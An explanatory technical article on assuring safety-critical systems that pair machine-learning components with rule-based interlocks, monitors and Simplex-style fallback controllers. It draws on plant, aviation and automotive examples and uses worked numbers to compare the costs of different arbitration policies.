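# Assuring systems that combine machine learning with rule-based components

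## What are the learned and rule-based parts, and why does their combination matter?

Many safety-critical systems, including some process plants, road vehicles and aircraft, combine rule-based and learned parts. Engineers specify the behaviour of the rule-based parts in advance, for instance as an alarm limit or a rule that shuts a machine down. The learned parts are models that get their behaviour from data through machine learning (ML). Assuring such a system means gathering evidence that the whole system is safe enough to use, including the logic that determines what happens when the two parts give different outputs.

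A chemical plant might have a reactor that must not overheat. Sensors send temperatures, pressures and flows to the control room, where an alarm goes off if any important reading leaves the range that engineers have set for it. A machine-learning model also checks all the readings together and raises an alert when their pattern differs from that of past normal operation. The model can detect faults that the fixed limits miss. For example, if deposits start to clog the cooling line, the flow of cooling water drops slightly and the reactor runs slightly warmer. Both readings may stay within their limits for days, but the model can detect the problem because that combination of values never occurred while the line was clean.

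A real power plant used the same arrangement as the invented reactor. *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, second edition, March 2021), issued jointly by three Japanese government bodies, describes the case. The plant monitored upper and lower limits on every piece of equipment, but equipment still stopped unexpectedly at times because of faults that this monitoring could not detect. The company therefore added a model that had learned the pattern of normal operation from past readings. The model gives operators a graph of how far the plant has strayed from that pattern, along with the variables responsible. In the guidelines' illustration, the signs appear three days before the fault.

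### The vocabulary, in one plant

The model is an *ML component*, a software part whose behaviour comes from data. For early fault detection, the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes assumes a model that trains on normal operation alone, because plant faults are rare and hard to collect in any variety. Anything outside the normal region then counts as a sign of trouble. Chiyoda Corporation and Seibu Oil, whose system is among the cases in the council's *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021), instead use a model that predicts one sensor's reading from the other data, presumably so that a gap between the predicted and actual readings can serve as the warning.

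The limits are *rule-based components*, meaning that engineers wrote out their behaviour. Plants can set several limits on the same reading. A diagram in Honeywell's *Safety Life Cycle Per IEC ISA 61511* (2017) shows a rising value first reaching an alarm level, at which an operator has to act, and then a trip level, at which an automatic system shuts the process down. Beyond that, only a mechanical shutdown is left. The automatic trip is an example of an interlock. It puts the reactor in a *safe state*, a condition in which the equipment can do no harm. Here, that means the feed valve is shut, the heater is off and the cooling is on. Restarting a plant after an unexpected shutdown is expensive, so designers cannot let every slight doubt trip the reactor.

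An interlock is an *independent safety system* because it protects the reactor regardless of the model's inputs, computations or outputs. An *external safety mechanism* also consists of rules, but it limits or overrides the model's output. For example, the engineering company JGC paired a model that predicts how fast pipes corrode with its existing corrosion calculation, so that the calculation can correct the model's predictions.

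Both kinds of component can make two kinds of error. A *missed detection* is a real danger that a component reports as normal, such as a clogged cooling line that triggers no alert. A *false alarm* is an alert when nothing is wrong, such as when the line is clean and only the weather has changed. Lowering the model's alert threshold reduces missed detections but increases false alarms, and so does lowering a rule's upper limit on temperature. The Liaison Council treats missed detections as a safety issue and false alarms mostly as a productivity issue, since operators who must check too many alerts lose time and the plant loses production. It wants false alarms below an agreed level and missed detections as low as possible. It sets no fixed figure for missed detections because plants have too few recorded faults to test one against.

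For the interlock, engineers measure the risk of a miss as a *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that a safety function fails when it is needed. ABB's *Functional Safety Jargon Buster* (2018) defines the average version as the probability that a device is in a failed state when a demand arrives. If the trip was needed 100 times across a group of identical plants and the feed valve stuck open twice, the estimate would be 0.02.

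The functional safety standards, mainly IEC 61508 and its process-industry companion IEC 61511, grade the dependability of safety functions on four *safety integrity levels* (SILs). For functions that the plant rarely needs, SIL 1 corresponds to a probability of failure on demand between 0.01 and 0.1, so the sticking valve would fall in that band. Each higher level is ten times stricter. Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial sensors, translates SIL 1 as at most one dangerous failure in ten demands and SIL 2 as at most one in a hundred. *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low / undefined safety integrity*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive for its own inspectors, uses the term "sub-SIL" for functions below this scale, which cut risk by a factor of ten or less. The Japanese scheme allows an ML component SIL 1 at most.

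The *arbiter* is the logic that compares the outputs of the learned and rule-based parts and selects the system's action. In the reactor's case, it might be a few lines in the control software that determine whether the model's alert sounds the alarm by itself or only when a limit has also been crossed. Because the arbiter is so small, it is easy to leave out of a safety analysis.

### Why the two parts need different evidence

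An interlock might shut the feed valve when at least two of three pressure sensors read above 8 bar. Each sensor is either above the limit or not, so there are eight combinations, and an engineer can check them all in a few minutes. Larger logic has too many combinations to list, but software tools can sometimes prove that a given command always follows a given condition. Such checks and proofs provide strong evidence of a kind that is seldom available for a learned model.

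However, checking the eight combinations gives evidence about the rule, which covers only what the people who wrote it foresaw. The check can't establish that 8 bar was the right number or that pressure was the right quantity to monitor. In the power plant above, nothing suggests that the limits malfunctioned. The equipment stopped because of faults for which nobody had written a limit. Writing those limits may not have been possible, because it would be very hard to write a rule for every abnormal relation among dozens of readings, at every production rate and in every season.

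*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers and researchers from the aircraft, rail and car industries, says that machine learning is usually used for complex tasks that are difficult to achieve with step-by-step programming. It also describes two differences that matter for certification. Data determine the behaviour of an ML component, whereas instructions determine the behaviour of classical software. Learning is also fundamentally statistical and involves chance, while classical software is essentially deterministic. A trained model may well give the same output for the same input every time, but chance affects which examples enter the training data and where the training process ends up.

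The white paper separates three sources of error in a trained model, which the sensor-predicting model at Seibu Oil can illustrate. Nobody knows exactly the true relation between the target sensor and the other readings.

- *Approximation error* arises because the developers chose a family of possible functions, and even the best member of that family may not match the true relation. A straight-line model cannot follow a curve.
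- *Estimation error* arises because the training data are only a sample. If the records contain little winter operation, the function that fits them best may be a poor one in January.
- *Optimisation error* arises because the training procedure searches for the best-fitting function and may stop at one that is merely better than its neighbours.

An inspector cannot find any of these by reading the program line by line, since the same code, trained on different data, produces a different model. The Liaison Council also concludes that validating the code is not enough, and that evidence has to cover the whole process, from the choice of data through training and testing to upkeep in operation. Upkeep matters because the plant can change after the model is trained. The Council warns that ML components in chemical plants can be strongly affected by sunlight, wind direction, and even the removal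 of a neighbouring piece of equipment that nobody thought of as part of the system. Such a change may leave a model's learned picture of "normal" out of date, while an alarm limit on reactor pressure keeps doing the same thing as before.

Testing how reliably a model detects faults is difficult because faults are rare. To claim with 95% confidence that the model misses fewer than one fault in ten, testers need it to detect about 29 faults without a miss (0.9 to the power 29 is just under 0.05). Those faults must be independent and typical of the ones that will occur at the plant. To claim fewer than one in a hundred, testers need about 300. A plant that seldom breaks down will take a long time to record even 29. The Council expects developers to fill the gap with simulated faults, but that evidence depends on the quality of the simulator, which must also be validated.

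People in the industry also disagree about whether a good test record suffices. Some hold that a fault-detection model is unusable unless engineers can identify the cause of an abnormality and explain how it leads to the abnormality. The Council is more permissive. Because much of the value of machine learning lies in correlations that nobody has yet explained, it would allow their use provided that the plant owner and the vendor have an agreement that secures safety. This seems reasonable for an early-warning model backed by an interlock, but much less so for a model with no backup. Whether a good test record suffices therefore depends on the rest of the system.

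A valve that sticks can be given a failure probability. For software, the Council points out, IEC 61508 instead prescribes development techniques for each safety integrity level (SIL), because a probability is hard to set for any software, including rule-based software. An interlock with simple logic has better evidence than a trained model, but not all of that evidence is a number that can be multiplied by the model's error rate.

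### Joining the parts

One plant owner told the Council that, without a proper assessment of reliability, the company could entrust only unimportant equipment to AI. Such equipment may not need maintenance at all, so there was little point in using AI. Pairing the model with rules is one way to solve this problem. If an independent system already keeps the equipment safe, the Council accepts that the model may need no safety requirement of its own. In the Council's example, a plant's model detects wear in a mixing machine from vibration data several months before a failure. The owner uses the results only to plan maintenance and purchases, and a separate system handles safety.

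Plants can combine the learned and rule-based parts in different ways. At Seibu Oil, the model's warning goes to staff, who decide whether to change the operation or repair an instrument, with separate alert and shutdown systems as backup. In another of the Liaison Council's practical examples, from the oil company ENEOS and the AI developer Preferred Networks, the model's output sets the plant's operating parameters directly, with interlocks and safety valves as backup. A missed or wrong output would have different consequences in the two cases, even if the models were equally accurate.

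The Liaison Council acknowledges this in a single passage of its guidelines, where it writes that the quality of the whole system depends on how the ML components combine with the other components. Its example is a rule for comparing their outputs, with automatic operation when they are consistent and human judgement when they are not. The Council does not recommend this rule or examine when it would be safe.

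From there on, the guidelines assess only the ML component. The Council leaves the quality of the other components to existing standards for functional safety and software, does not address hardware failures or operating procedures, and warns that following the guidelines alone cannot make a whole plant safe. The arbiter fits awkwardly into this division. It is ordinary software, so the existing standards apply, and an engineer can check that it meets its specification. But whether the specification is any good depends on how often the model errs and whether it errs in the same situations as the limits. Assessing the model and the rules separately will not establish both.

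The reactor shows why the combination can matter. Suppose both components do their own jobs well, and the reactor can go wrong in two ways. The cooling line may clog over three days while every reading stays inside its limits. The model detects this, but the limits do not. Or a valve may jam and send the pressure past its limit within a minute. The limit detects this, but the model does not, because in this plant it works on hourly averages.

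If the arbiter raises an alarm only when both components report danger, it screens out most false alarms. But the system then misses both faults, including the pressure surge, which the plant used to catch before it had the model. Adding a good model has therefore made the plant less safe. If the arbiter instead raises an alarm when either component reports danger, the system catches both faults, but the operators have to deal with the false alarms of both components. The model and the limits are the same in both versions, and only one line of the arbiter differs.

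Under the rule in the Council's illustration, both faults produce a disagreement, so both become *referrals*, cases that the system passes to a person. This works well for the clogged line, since the operator has days to look into it. A minute may be too short for the operator to deal with the jammed valve, so the plant should have an interlock that acts without waiting for the arbiter or the operator. A third fault that neither the model nor the limits detect would produce no disagreement, and the reactor would keep running.

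## How can a rule-based component check, limit or replace a learned one?

A rule-based component can be combined with a learned one in several ways. The system can compare their outputs and call a person when they differ, as in the Liaison Council's illustration. The rules can also overrule the model, keep its output within a range, protect the equipment without any connection to the model, or stand by to take over from it. These arrangements differ in what information the rule-based part receives and which part has final control of the equipment, and those two choices largely determine which of the model's failures the system can withstand.

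### Overruling or limiting the model's output

An external safety mechanism sits between the learned model and the equipment. Suppose the model uses sensor readings to propose a feed rate for the reactor. A rule then passes the proposal on, changes it or blocks it. For example, the rule might block any rate that would produce more heat than the cooling water can carry away.

Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, review the designs aircraft engineers already use and ask how well each suits machine learning. In what they call an *active-monitor* design, the monitor can block outputs that are wrong or come at the wrong time, either by disconnecting them or by marking them as invalid for the equipment downstream. It doesn't replace what it blocks, so the design suits only functions the system can do without for a while.

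The design is worthwhile when the monitor is much simpler than the function it monitors. Aviation grades development rigour from level A, the strictest, to level E, and engineers can build the monitor to level A and the complex function only to level C. A monitor for an ML component may not be simple. It's easy to check that a reported altitude is physically possible, but to check a camera model's report that the sky ahead is empty, the monitor has to repeat the search for aircraft. Fenn and colleagues add that many monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs are themselves ML components, so they need the same kind of evidence as the model.

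Monitors also reduce availability, because they sometimes reject good outputs. At ten checks a second, a monitor that rejects one good output in 10,000 does so 3.6 times an hour.

A supervisor that limits the model's output interrupts the process less. If the permitted feed rate is 0 to 40 litres a minute and the model outputs 55, the supervisor reduces the rate to 40 and the reactor keeps running. However, the limit doesn't catch a wrong output inside the range. If the cooling line has clogged and the right rate is 5, the supervisor will still allow 38. Engineers can make the range depend on the state of the cooling, but then the supervisor needs reliable readings of it.

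Fenn and colleagues discuss two designs from road vehicles that have this difficulty. In one, a model estimates the grip between tyres and road and its own uncertainty, and a rule substitutes a worst-case value when the uncertainty is too high. The rule does nothing when the grip estimate is wrong but the estimated uncertainty is low. In the other design, a network draws a box around each object in a camera image, and a rule enlarges the box by a factor based on how accurate the boxes were in training. This protects against badly placed boxes but not against objects the network misses, because they have no box to enlarge.

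A *safety filter* can also limit a learned controller, by changing its proposed command as little as possible while keeping the system inside a safe set. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, list its drawbacks. The filter has to solve an optimisation problem in every control cycle, and for some kinds of system it is hard to guarantee a solution in time. Near the edge of the safe set, it can also switch on and off rapidly, which wears out the actuators. A system can instead blend the learned command with a safe one, giving the safe one more weight as danger approaches. This makes control smoother but is hard to prove safe, because two sensible commands can cancel out. For example, if the model steers left around an obstacle and the safe controller steers right, the average of the two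 commands steers straight into it.

### Protecting the equipment from outside

The model's output never passes through an independent safety system. The reactor's interlock, for example, has its own pressure sensors, logic and valve. Here, a safety function without AI protects equipment that AI controls. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022), a presentation of the draft technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, lists this arrangement as a separate use of functional safety.

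The interlock therefore works even if an attacker controls the model. Like any rule, however, it covers only what its designers foresaw. For example, it will not trip if the learned controller lets a toxic by-product build up at normal pressure.

The model's quality still matters, because the accident rate is the rate of demands on the interlock times its probability of failure on demand. If that probability is 0.01 and the learned controller drives the reactor to the trip point once every ten years, the interlock fails to stop an accident about once every 1,000 years. If the controller does so every year, that rises to about once every 100 years. Each successful trip also interrupts production, so a poor model will often leave the plant idle even if a good interlock keeps it fairly safe.

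### Running the parts side by side

In a parallel arrangement, two or more components each process sensor data, and an arbiter combines their outputs. No component has authority over another. *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Gulati and Yan, 2019) surveys such designs for automated driving. One component might detect obstacles with stereo cameras and another with a laser scanner. As with the reactor's alarm, the arbiter can act when either component reports an obstacle (an OR rule) or only when both do (an AND rule). With more components, it can wait until a set number agree.

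Parallel components cover errors that only one of them makes, but not *common-cause failures*, in which one cause, such as dirt on a shared sensor, makes several components fail. How much they reduce availability depends on the rule for combining them. In their slides, Egawa and Mariani reserve redundant ML components with a voter for cases in which engineers know neither a safe backup nor safe limits. Considering backups and limits first seems right, since a known limit is easier to check than the independence of two trained models.

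### A learned controller with a verified fallback

After a rule-based component blocks a bad command, the equipment may still need another one. A car at speed, for example, needs some command at every moment. One established aircraft design keeps a backup function ready, but relies on the main function to detect its own failure and hand over. This works for equipment that stops producing output when it fails. A neural network given a picture of thick fog will still produce numbers, and Fenn and colleagues know of little evidence that ML components can diagnose themselves. They therefore propose combining the backup with a separate monitor.

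That combination is the core of the *Simplex architecture*, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered for control systems. Engineers also call it *run-time assurance*, or *doer/checker* when they want to stress the division of labour. It has three parts:

- The *learned controller* does the job well most of the time, but nobody can prove that it is safe.
- The *safe controller* is simple enough to verify. It may be slow or uncomfortable, and it may do nothing except stop.
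- The *decision module* is the arbiter. It receives the state of the system and the learned controller's proposed command, and it determines which controller's command reaches the equipment.

The decision module must switch to the safe controller while the system is still in a *recoverable state*, one from which that controller can keep it out of danger. A car travelling at 20 m/s, 30 m from a wall, has not hit anything, but ordinary braking can't stop it in time. A system that starts in a recoverable state must also remain in the set of recoverable states while the safe controller is running.

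In each cycle, the decision module works out which states the system could reach before the next check if it followed the learned controller's proposed command. If all of them are recoverable, the learned controller keeps control. Otherwise the safe controller takes over immediately, while the current state is still recoverable. A system that starts in a recoverable state therefore stays in one, even if the learned controller is badly trained, out of date or malicious. Simplex is attractive for machine learning mainly because its safety proof needs no assumptions about the behaviour of the learned controller, which is hard to verify.

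The argument assumes that the decision module receives the true state, that the equipment responds as predicted, and that a suitable safe controller exists and works. Such a controller is harder to provide for an aircraft, which it has to keep flying, than for a car, which it can usually brake to a stop.

### The stopping distance

Take a car approaching a stationary obstacle, with full braking as its safe controller. Half a second passes between the switch and the moment the brakes take hold, and the brakes then slow the car by 6 m/s every second. At speed v, with delay t and braking rate b, the car needs

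stopping distance = v × t + v² / (2 × b).

At 20 m/s, the vehicle travels 10 m during the delay and 33.3 m while braking, so it needs 43.3 m to stop. A state at that speed is recoverable if the obstacle is at least 43.3 m away.

The decision module checks every 0.1 s, and the car covers 2 m between checks. If 44 m remain at one check and the module lets the learned controller continue, only 42 m will remain at the next, which is too late to switch. The module therefore has to switch by 45.3 m.

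| Speed | Delay | Braking | Needed to stop | Switch by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 5 m | 8.3 m | 13.3 m | 14.3 m |
| 20 m/s | 10 m | 33.3 m | 43.3 m | 45.3 m |
| 30 m/s | 15 m | 75 m | 90 m | 93 m |

These figures assume that the learned controller holds its speed until the next check. If it might accelerate at 3 m/s², the car could be travelling at 20.3 m/s by then, and the switch has to happen by 46.5 m. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (Kobayashi, Bondu and Ishikawa, 2024) builds this worst case into the switching condition for a car that must stop at a fixed point on the hard shoulder. Its decision module looks two cycles ahead at maximum acceleration, because the choice it makes now governs the following cycle. Looking two cycles ahead would move the switch in the example here to 49.7 m.

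Returning control to the learned controller needs a condition too. Suppose the module switches at 45.3 m. When the car has slowed to 3.3 m/s, about 2.9 m from the obstacle, it passes the original test again, since a slow car can stop in little space. If the module then returned control to a learned controller that doesn't detect the obstacle, the car would speed up, brake a moment later, and keep jerking forward like this up to the obstacle. The usual remedy is to make the condition for returning control stricter than the condition for taking it away. The module might wait until the obstacle has gone or until the car has twice the distance it needs to stop.

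Jäger and colleagues use such a margin. Their safe controller keeps control until the system is well inside a smaller region around normal operation. In their simulations, the exact size of the margin made no systematic difference, which they attribute to the shape and size of the recoverable set. Kobayashi and colleagues return control as soon as the two-cycle test passes.

### When the distance or the model of the car is wrong

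If the distance estimate is too long, the car can hit the obstacle even though the braking rule works exactly as designed. With an estimate 1 m too long, the decision module switches 1 m too late, and the car hits the obstacle at about 3.5 m/s. With an overestimate of 10%, a reported 45.3 m is really 41.2 m. In the worst case the switch comes one cycle after that, and the car is still moving at 7 m/s, or 25 km/h, when it reaches the obstacle.

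Engineers can allow for a known error by raising the threshold. If the distance estimate may be up to 10% too long, the module should switch at a reported 49.9 m. When the estimate is correct, the car then brakes 4.5 m earlier than necessary, which reduces availability somewhat. No margin helps if the obstacle is missing from the data, because the module then has no distance to compare with the threshold, and the car hits the obstacle at full speed.

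The braking rate is just as important. On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s², the car needs 60 m to stop. If it switches with 43.3 m left, it arrives at 11.5 m/s.

In the simulation in *A Safety-Critical Decision Making and Control Framework* (Aksjonov and Kyrki, 2022), a neural network controls the throttle of a car turning left across the path of an oncoming one, and a rule applies the brakes when the distance to the crossing point falls to the braking distance. The controller is given the positions and speeds of both cars, and the paper explicitly excludes perception from its scope. The braking formula also has no delay term. At the simulation's speed limit of 25 km/h and with braking at 5 m/s², the formula gives 4.8 m, to which a half-second delay would add 3.5 m. The simulation therefore supports the switching logic for one manoeuvre with perfect information, but it doesn't establish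 that a car with real sensors would be safe.

Jäger and colleagues provide better evidence on this point, because they took the same design from equations to a real wheeled robot, which had to stay within 1 m of a path. They calculated in advance the states from which its safe controllers could recover, then reversed the main controller's steering to see whether the decision module would react in time. The module predicted the robot's state one cycle (0.05 s) ahead.

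The robot stayed within the limit when the team simulated it with the same equations they had used for the calculation, straying at most 0.98 m in four sets of 1,000 runs. The same one-cycle prediction let it stray by as much as 3.3 m in a more realistic simulator with wheel slip and sensor noise. On the real robot, deviations reached 11.4 m. With a ten-cycle prediction, the simulator runs stayed within the limit, but the real robot still exceeded it three times when it could switch between two safe controllers. Only the fifteen-cycle prediction, which looked 0.75 s ahead, kept every configuration within 0.69 m on the circular test tracks.

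The proof was correct for the equations, but its result was far off for the actual robot. The longer prediction fixed the problem in these tests, but the team found the right length by trial. Jäger and colleagues suggest including wheel slip and actuator delay in the advance calculation, which would give the margin a firmer basis. The inputs to the decision module raised a similar difficulty. The software estimates how sharply the path bends by averaging over neighbouring points. Averaging over too many points can hide the start of a sharp bend, while averaging over too few makes the estimate respond to noise and causes unnecessary switches.

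### Taking over less often

Simplex protects against almost anything the learned controller might do, but it tends to intervene too often. Engineers can rarely calculate the exact set of recoverable states, so they use a smaller set that they can prove recoverable, and the decision module treats every state outside it as unrecoverable. The car then brakes in situations the learned controller would have handled safely. Most later variants try to reduce these unnecessary takeovers.

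One way to limit a learned controller is to back it up with several safe controllers. Jäger and colleagues used a slow one that can recover from larger errors and a fast one that recovers sooner, and let the learned controller continue as long as either could rescue the robot. In simulation, this raised the average deviation at which the system took over only slightly, from about 0.4 m to 0.44 m. They also tested it with a neural network that had learned to drive by imitating a person. Over three runs on an urban track, excluding the start and the end, the safe controllers stepped in three times, for about a second at most, and the robot stayed within 0.42 m of its path. The checks fit easily within the 50 ms cycle, taking 0.03 ms on average and 4.1 ms at worst.

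*Black-box Simplex* checks commands while the system runs, so it doesn't need a recoverable set calculated in advance. As Jäger and colleagues describe this family of designs, the decision module checks whole sequences of proposed commands and uses a stored safe sequence if the check doesn't finish in time. In the car, a sequence might be "hold speed for one cycle, then brake to a stop". If the module can verify it, the car carries out the first step and keeps the rest as its new emergency plan. If not, the car carries out the emergency plan from the cycle before. Because the check concerns only the present situation, it can permit more than a general rule could. However, it requires heavy computation under a deadline, and the prediction still depends on a correct model of the car and its surroundings.

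*Neural Simplex* adds limited communication from the safe controller to the learned one, so that fewer fallbacks are needed. Aksjonov and Kyrki use a related idea during training. Their network loses 25 points of reward whenever the emergency brake takes over, which encourages it to drive without triggering the brake. In the runs they present, this network never triggered the brake, while a second network trained without the penalty triggered it when giving way. Training with the penalty makes takeovers rarer in familiar situations, but it gives no assurance about unfamiliar ones, so the brake is still needed for those.

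Their network learns by *reinforcement learning*, which is trial and error with a numerical reward, and some of the errors would be dangerous on a real machine. A *shield* blocks individual unsafe actions instead of handing the whole task to another controller. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s, 46 m from the obstacle, and that small changes of speed take effect at once. If it accelerates at 3 m/s² for one cycle, it can no longer stop in time, so the shield blocks that action but still allows the car to hold its speed. At 45 m, the shield blocks holding speed as well, but slowing gently at 2 m/s² leaves just enough room to stop. A Simplex module with the 45.3 m threshold would already have applied full braking.

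*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) includes both shielding and switching in the run-time layer of its proposed design for vehicles and robots. The two share a weakness. A shield checks actions against a model of the world, so if an obstacle is missing from that model, accelerating appears as safe as any other action.

### Extending Simplex to perception

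When the ML component is a controller, the decision module only has to check whether the car can still stop, not whether the model is wrong. If the ML component is instead the obstacle detector, that check may use a wrong state, so the rule-based part needs its own way of detecting obstacles.

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) describes and extends Perception Simplex, which uses a conventional algorithm to check a car's learned perception system. The algorithm uses laser scanner data to look for anything solid in front of the car, without trying to classify it. It is certain to detect an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle's height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the scanner and the settings. If the learned system misses a dangerous obstacle that the algorithm has found, the car brakes to a full stop.

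The height condition also limits the speed. With invented values of k = 0.01 and b = 0.1 m, detection of a 0.4 m obstacle is certain only within 30 m. In the worked example, a car that must switch by 30 m can travel at no more than 15.7 m/s, or about 57 km/h. The guarantee also requires working sensors and obstacles that are stationary or moving away from the car, so it doesn't cover a child who runs into the road.

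Perception Simplex reduces availability because the laser algorithm has no information about lanes, so a parked car beside the road can cause an emergency stop. *Synergistic Simplex* addresses this with communication in both directions. The safety layer can report an obstacle to the learned planner and request a new plan, and it brakes only if the new plan is still unsafe. It also uses the learned lane detector's output to brake for an obstacle in the car's own lane, release the throttle for one in the next lane, and ignore the rest.

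Safety layers don't normally depend on ML components, but Bansal and colleagues work out when they can. They model the software as a network of functions, with arrows showing how information flows. The safety layer may use an ML output if no path of arrows connects that output with the obstacle detector in either direction. It may not use an output that feeds the detector, because one fault could then disable both the detector and its check. They prove that the original guarantee still holds under these conditions: the car is safe if the obstacle detector fails and the lane detector works.

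The proof is valid under its assumptions, but I think the restriction to a working lane detector matters more than the paper suggests. Suppose the obstacle detector misses an obstacle in the car's lane and the lane detector wrongly places it in the next lane. Perception Simplex would brake, whereas Synergistic Simplex would only release the throttle. Bansal and colleagues argue that the original guarantee never covered a faulty lane detector, because a car with one is in danger anyway. They also give a formula for the added risk when both detectors have failed. Let f₁ be the chance that the lane fault causes an accident directly, f₂ the chance that the missed obstacle causes one in an unprotected car, and f₃ the chance that the lane fault misleads the safety layer. The probability of an accident is f₁ with Perception Simplex and f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ with Synergistic Simplex. They call the increase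 marginal, but with invented values of f₁ = 0.1, f₂ = 0.9 and f₃ = 0.5, the probability rises from 10% to about 50%, compared with 91% with no safety layer.

How much this matters depends on how often the detectors fail together. The paper's definition of independence only rules out a path from one detector to the other. It allows both to use data from the same camera, or from the same early layers of one network, so glare could make both fail at once.

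The main experiment used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, in daylight and without other traffic. The team recorded the learned driver's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present to simulate a complete failure to detect it. They ran each system ten times with the obstacle in the car's lane and ten times with it close by in the next lane. The version of Synergistic Simplex in this test had only the link from the lane detector to the safety layer.

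| System | Obstacle in lane: collisions | Obstacle in lane: routes completed | Obstacle in next lane: routes completed | Time for completed routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

The car never hit the obstacle in the next lane, so the right-hand columns measure only availability. The lane information turned most of the needless emergency stops into brief slowdowns. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, neither protected system completed the route, because the team ended each run once the car had stopped.

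A separate test in the nuPlan simulator covered the link in the other direction, because the learned driver in CARLA couldn't accept a request for a new plan. The car got past the obstacle in 29 of 39 runs (74%), in cases where the planner began to change lanes before the car reached the braking zone. No test combined both links in one vehicle.

The laser scanner in the CARLA tests delivered data only twice a second. At 20 m/s, a car covers 10 m between scans, so in the worked example the switch would have to come by 53.3 m instead of 45.3 m, no matter how fast the decision module runs. The team also assumed correct lane detection throughout and injected faults only into the response to obstacles. The experiment therefore measures how much the new link improves availability but does not test its main risk.

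## Which output should the system follow when the two disagree?

When a learned model and a rule each report either danger or no danger, there are four possible combinations. Both raise an alarm, both stay silent, only the model raises an alarm, or only the rule does. The arbiter needs an instruction for each of them, and designers have several policies to choose from:

- *Either*: the system acts if at least one component raises an alarm.
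- *Both*: the system acts only if the two raise an alarm together.
- *Always the rule*: the model's output has no effect when the rule's output differs.
- *Always the model*: the reverse.
- *The more cautious output*: for plain alarms this is the same as "either", but for two recommended speeds it means driving at the lower one.
- *Majority*: a third component breaks the tie.
- *Referral*: a person decides.

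### An illustrative example

Suppose a plant makes 100,000 assessments, 100 of them during a real fault. The model misses 5% of faults and raises a false alarm in 2% of normal situations. The rule misses 20% of faults and raises a false alarm in 1% of normal situations. These figures are invented. Real components seldom have independent errors, but the example assumes them so that the percentages can be multiplied.

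Of the 100 faults, the model detects 95. The rule detects 80% of those 95, so both detect 76 and only the model detects 19. The rule also detects 80% of the 5 faults that the model misses, which is 4. Neither detects the remaining fault.

The model raises a false alarm in 2% of the 99,900 normal situations, or 1,998. The rule also raises a false alarm in 1% of those 1,998, or about 20, which leaves 1,978 from the model alone. The rule raises 999 false alarms in total, so 979 come from the rule alone.

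| Model | Rule | Real faults | Normal situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Alarm | 76 | 20 |
| Alarm | Silent | 19 | 1,978 |
| Silent | Alarm | 4 | 979 |
| Silent | Silent | 1 | 96,923 |

Each policy adds up different rows of this table.

| Policy | Missed faults | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Either | 1 | 2,977 |
| Both | 24 | 20 |
| Always the rule | 20 | 999 |
| Always the model | 5 | 1,998 |

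The two components disagree in 2,980 cases, of which 23 (about one in 130) are real faults. Referring disagreements to a person would miss only 1 fault and leave only 20 false alarms if the person judged every one correctly and in time, but people also make mistakes.

An alarm from the rule alone is real in about one case in 246, compared with about one in 105 for an alarm from the model alone, even though the rule raises half as many false alarms. The model misses few faults, so when it raises no alarm, that is good evidence that nothing is wrong. The absence of an alarm from the rule is weaker evidence because the rule misses one fault in five.

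### What each error costs

Acting on a row of the first table makes sense if the faults it catches outweigh the false alarms it adds. Acting on the model's lone alarms catches 19 faults and adds 1,978 false alarms, or 104 per fault, compared with 245 per fault for the rule's lone alarms.

If a missed fault costs between 1 and 104 times as much as a false alarm, "both" is therefore the cheapest policy. Between 104 and 245 times, following the model is cheapest, and above 245 times, "either" is cheapest. With these figures, always following the rule is never the cheapest policy, so anyone who prefers it needs a reason other than the measured error rates, such as doubt about the accuracy of those rates.

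In *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, Doran and Reif (2020) measured the "both" policy on a much simpler task. They gave 10,000 images of handwritten digits to pairs of neural networks and accepted an answer only if both networks gave it. In one pair, the first network was wrong on 1.60% of images and the second on 0.42%. They gave the same wrong answer on 0.19%, far more than independent errors would produce, and disagreed on 1.58%. Only 98.23% of images received an accepted, correct answer, a lower share than either network got right alone.

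They also tried adding up the two networks' scores and taking the digit with the highest total, which never leaves a case undecided. For one pair of networks, this gave 0.37% wrong answers. Requiring the same pair to agree gave 0.21% wrong answers and left 0.46% of cases undecided. Whether having fewer wrong answers is worth the undecided cases depends on what the system can do with them.

### Whether the system can stop safely, and how soon

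A reactor usually has a safe state, but a needless shutdown is expensive. One plant owner told the Liaison Council that an interruption caused by an AI defect would mean a huge loss, in injuries as well as money. Shutting down and restarting also carry some risk.

A vehicle's safe state depends on where it is. Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues (2023), in *The Safety Shell*, point out that a car standing in the fast lane of a motorway or on a railway crossing isn't safe. Braking to a standstill can also cause a crash. Suppose a car brakes hard from 20 m/s for an obstacle that doesn't exist, with another car following 15 m behind at the same speed. If the second driver takes one second to brake equally hard, the second car needs 20 m more than the first to stop, so it hits the first.

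The effect on the choice of policy is large. Assume that every missed fault causes an accident, and that a needless intervention causes one in 10,000 cases at the plant and in one in 100 on the road. With the error rates from the example, and treating the missed faults as missed obstacles for the car, the expected accidents are:

| Policy | Plant | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Either | 1.3 | 30.8 |
| Both | 24.0 | 24.2 |
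| Always the rule | 20.1 | 30.0 |
| Always the model | 5.2 | 25.0 |

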